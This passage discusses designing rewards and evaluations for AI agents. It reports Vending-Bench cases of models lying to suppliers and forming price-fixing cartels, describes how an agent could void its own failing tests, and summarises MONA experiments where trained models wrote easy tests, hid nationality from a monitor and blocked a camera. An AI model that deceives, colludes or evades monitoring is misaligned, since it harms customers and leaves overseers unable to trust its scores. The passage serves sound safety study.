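A larger problem is that an agent can also raise the balance by doing business dishonestly. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competitor had offered a lower price. In a version with several competing agents, it was the only one of three models to start price collusion. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

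A cartel can greatly distort the score. Suppose two agents run competing vending machines, buy cans of drink for $1 each, and sell 100 cans each at $1.20. Each agent makes $20. If they agree to charge $2 and sell 80 cans each, each makes $80. Their scores have quadrupled, but neither agent has become better at choosing stock or dealing with late deliveries.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier models but earned less, so anyone judging by the balance alone would rate it below them. It still joined cartels, though less often. Honesty may not explain the whole drop in earnings, because a model also earns less if dishonest suppliers can easily fool it.

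Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a later test in which three models could email each other under pseudonyms and began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a price floor, then quickly undercut it. On average, Claude Opus 5 ended with the most money, $11,182.

Whether cartel profits are artificial depends on what the evaluator wants to know. They are some evidence that a model can pursue a goal for a simulated year. They are much weaker evidence that it should run a real shop, whose owner could be fined for price-fixing. Andon Labs found the lies and cartels because it looked at what the agents did as well as what they earned. This takes a lot of work when a run produces millions of words, but a buyer choosing a model needs to know both how much it earned and how it behaved.

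### Criteria for a reward

These cases suggest five criteria for a training reward, each with a cost.

| Criterion | What it makes harder | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Charge for resources | Buying the outcome | The agent may avoid useful spending |
| Cap the stake | Large distortions | Exceptional work earns nothing extra |
| Avoid thresholds | Small pushes near a target | The reward pays for improvements that may not matter |
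| Average over periods the agent cannot fully cover | Brief distortions | Feedback is slower |
| Fix the action before the measurement | Interference during the measurement | The agent cannot respond to new information |

The charge has to include resources that never appear as spending, such as customers' patience, and a shop's owner can only estimate the right amount. If the owner charges the agent 5 cents for each email, a message to 10,000 customers costs $500. That prevents a lot of spam, but it also prevents a welcome reminder that would have brought in $400.

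Designers can often avoid thresholds easily. Suppose an agent earns $1,000 when its average rating reaches 4.5 stars. At 4.49, one more hundredth of a star is worth $1,000. If the owner instead pays $2,000 per star between 4.25 and 4.75, the agent can still earn up to $1,000, but the same hundredth is worth only $20. Some goals do have a threshold, though. A bridge that can carry 99% of the required load is not 99% as useful as one that can carry all of it. For these goals, the designer should keep the threshold and protect the measurement more carefully.

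An agent rewarded on a yearly average gets one reward a year instead of the twelve it would get from monthly scores, so it learns more slowly. The designer can recover some of the lost speed by running many agents at once, or by choosing a few measurement days at random and keeping them secret. Random days make each reward noisier, because a good agent will sometimes be measured on its bad days.

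Fixing the action means the agent finishes its work before anyone measures the result. For example, the trainer can have a forecaster submit its probability and then take away its tools until the event resolves. The trainer also has to cancel any scheduled emails and open market orders, since these could still affect the outcome. But a forecast submitted on Monday can't take account of Wednesday's news. For agents that have to work continuously, such as the one that heats an office, the trainer can keep the measurement times secret instead, though this is a weaker safeguard.

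### Criteria for an evaluation

An evaluator can limit what the agent is able to reach, publish how it computes the scores, and void results that someone has distorted.

Limiting an agent's reach usually means running it in a simulation or giving it read-only access. This protects the public as well as the score. But a test in which the agent cannot send email gives no evidence about what it would do with an email account. A sensible compromise is to let it send messages that reach only simulated people, though a capable model may notice that the people are not real.

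Publishing the method lets outsiders find mistakes. ForecastBench publishes its forecasts and data files, and *The copier line* used them to recompute the superforecasters' score and found how much weight each question had. But developers can also use the published method to see which questions are worth the most effort to influence. The evaluator can reduce this risk by publishing the formula in advance and withholding the exact questions and measurement times until afterwards.

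Voiding a result protects the ranking, but it wastes data and can create another way to cheat. *FutureWorld* discards every question whose answer is unavailable the next evening, and over five days it discarded about 36% of its questions. Most of the missing answers were probably just late or postponed. If late answers differ from on-time ones, for example because officials delay bad news, a model trained only on the on-time answers will learn a distorted picture of the world.

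The greater danger is that an agent could get its failing tests voided. Suppose an agent scores 1 in half of its tests and 0 in the rest. If it can recognise every failing test and void it by making an obviously suspicious trade, its average on the remaining tests rises from 0.5 to 1. The evaluator should therefore repeat voided tests, and count a voided test as a failure if the agent caused the distortion. That again requires evidence about who was responsible.

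### Approving actions instead of rewarding results

A designer who cannot find an outcome that is safe to reward can change how the agent learns. An ordinary agent learns to take an action now if that action leads to enough reward later. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead score each action during training only on its immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be, a method they call MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). The agent can still follow a long plan, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer in advance.

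Ordinary training strengthens the agent's decision to buy 30 second-hand board games to raise their average price at the end of the week, because the higher price later brings a reward. Under MONA, the decision earns only the publisher's approval at the time the agent makes it. A publisher who sees the agent spending its marketing budget on second-hand copies of the publisher's own game will probably not approve, even without understanding why the agent is buying them.

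Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three environments. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program and earned a reward for passing its own tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass. It got a high reward, but its programs did badly on separate, better tests. The MONA model got a lower reward but wrote better programs.

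In the second environment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision using only the summary. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor detected almost none of this. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality.

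In the third environment, the grid with the camera, an agent that looked far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent did not. When the researchers made the overseer's estimates less accurate, they could still find a planning horizon that let the agent complete the task without cheating, though that horizon sometimes had to be longer than one step.

The agents trained with MONA and with ordinary training received the same feedback, so better supervision does not explain the difference between them. However, the researchers deliberately built a multi-step trick into all three environments, and the two environments with language models had only two steps each. The results show that MONA can remove the incentive to use such a trick, but they do not show that it would work as well for an agent running a business for a year.

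MONA does not prevent manipulation that takes only one step. If the immediate reward is the current price, an agent can still raise that price with a single purchase. The designer also decides what counts as a step, and if a step is a whole day of trading, the agent can buy during the settlement window and collect the reward within the same step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making a step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. The agent also has an incentive to mislead the overseer about an action's effects.

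The overseer also cannot safely wait to see whether an action worked before approving it. In another version of the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of a model made from the agent's summaries. The agent learned to influence this copy through the tone of the summaries, and nationality again affected the decisions. Farquhar and colleagues also consider using a prediction market to supply the approval, but warn that traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward, and so cause the overseer to approve the trick.

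MONA can rule out good strategies that nobody understands in advance. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move in Go that experts at first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Silver and Sutton wanted to escape this limit on human judgement. *The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem* also argues that MONA is too limiting and predicts that very capable AI will need long-term goals, though it describes this as bad news.

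In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because people could still detect and correct most reward hacking. A forecaster trained on past questions still has little need for MONA, since it cannot change events that have already happened. MONA is more useful for an agent with a trading account and an email address, which can combine small, ordinary actions into a manipulation that no one expected. But the agent's owner may want the kind of unexpected plan that an overseer would reject.
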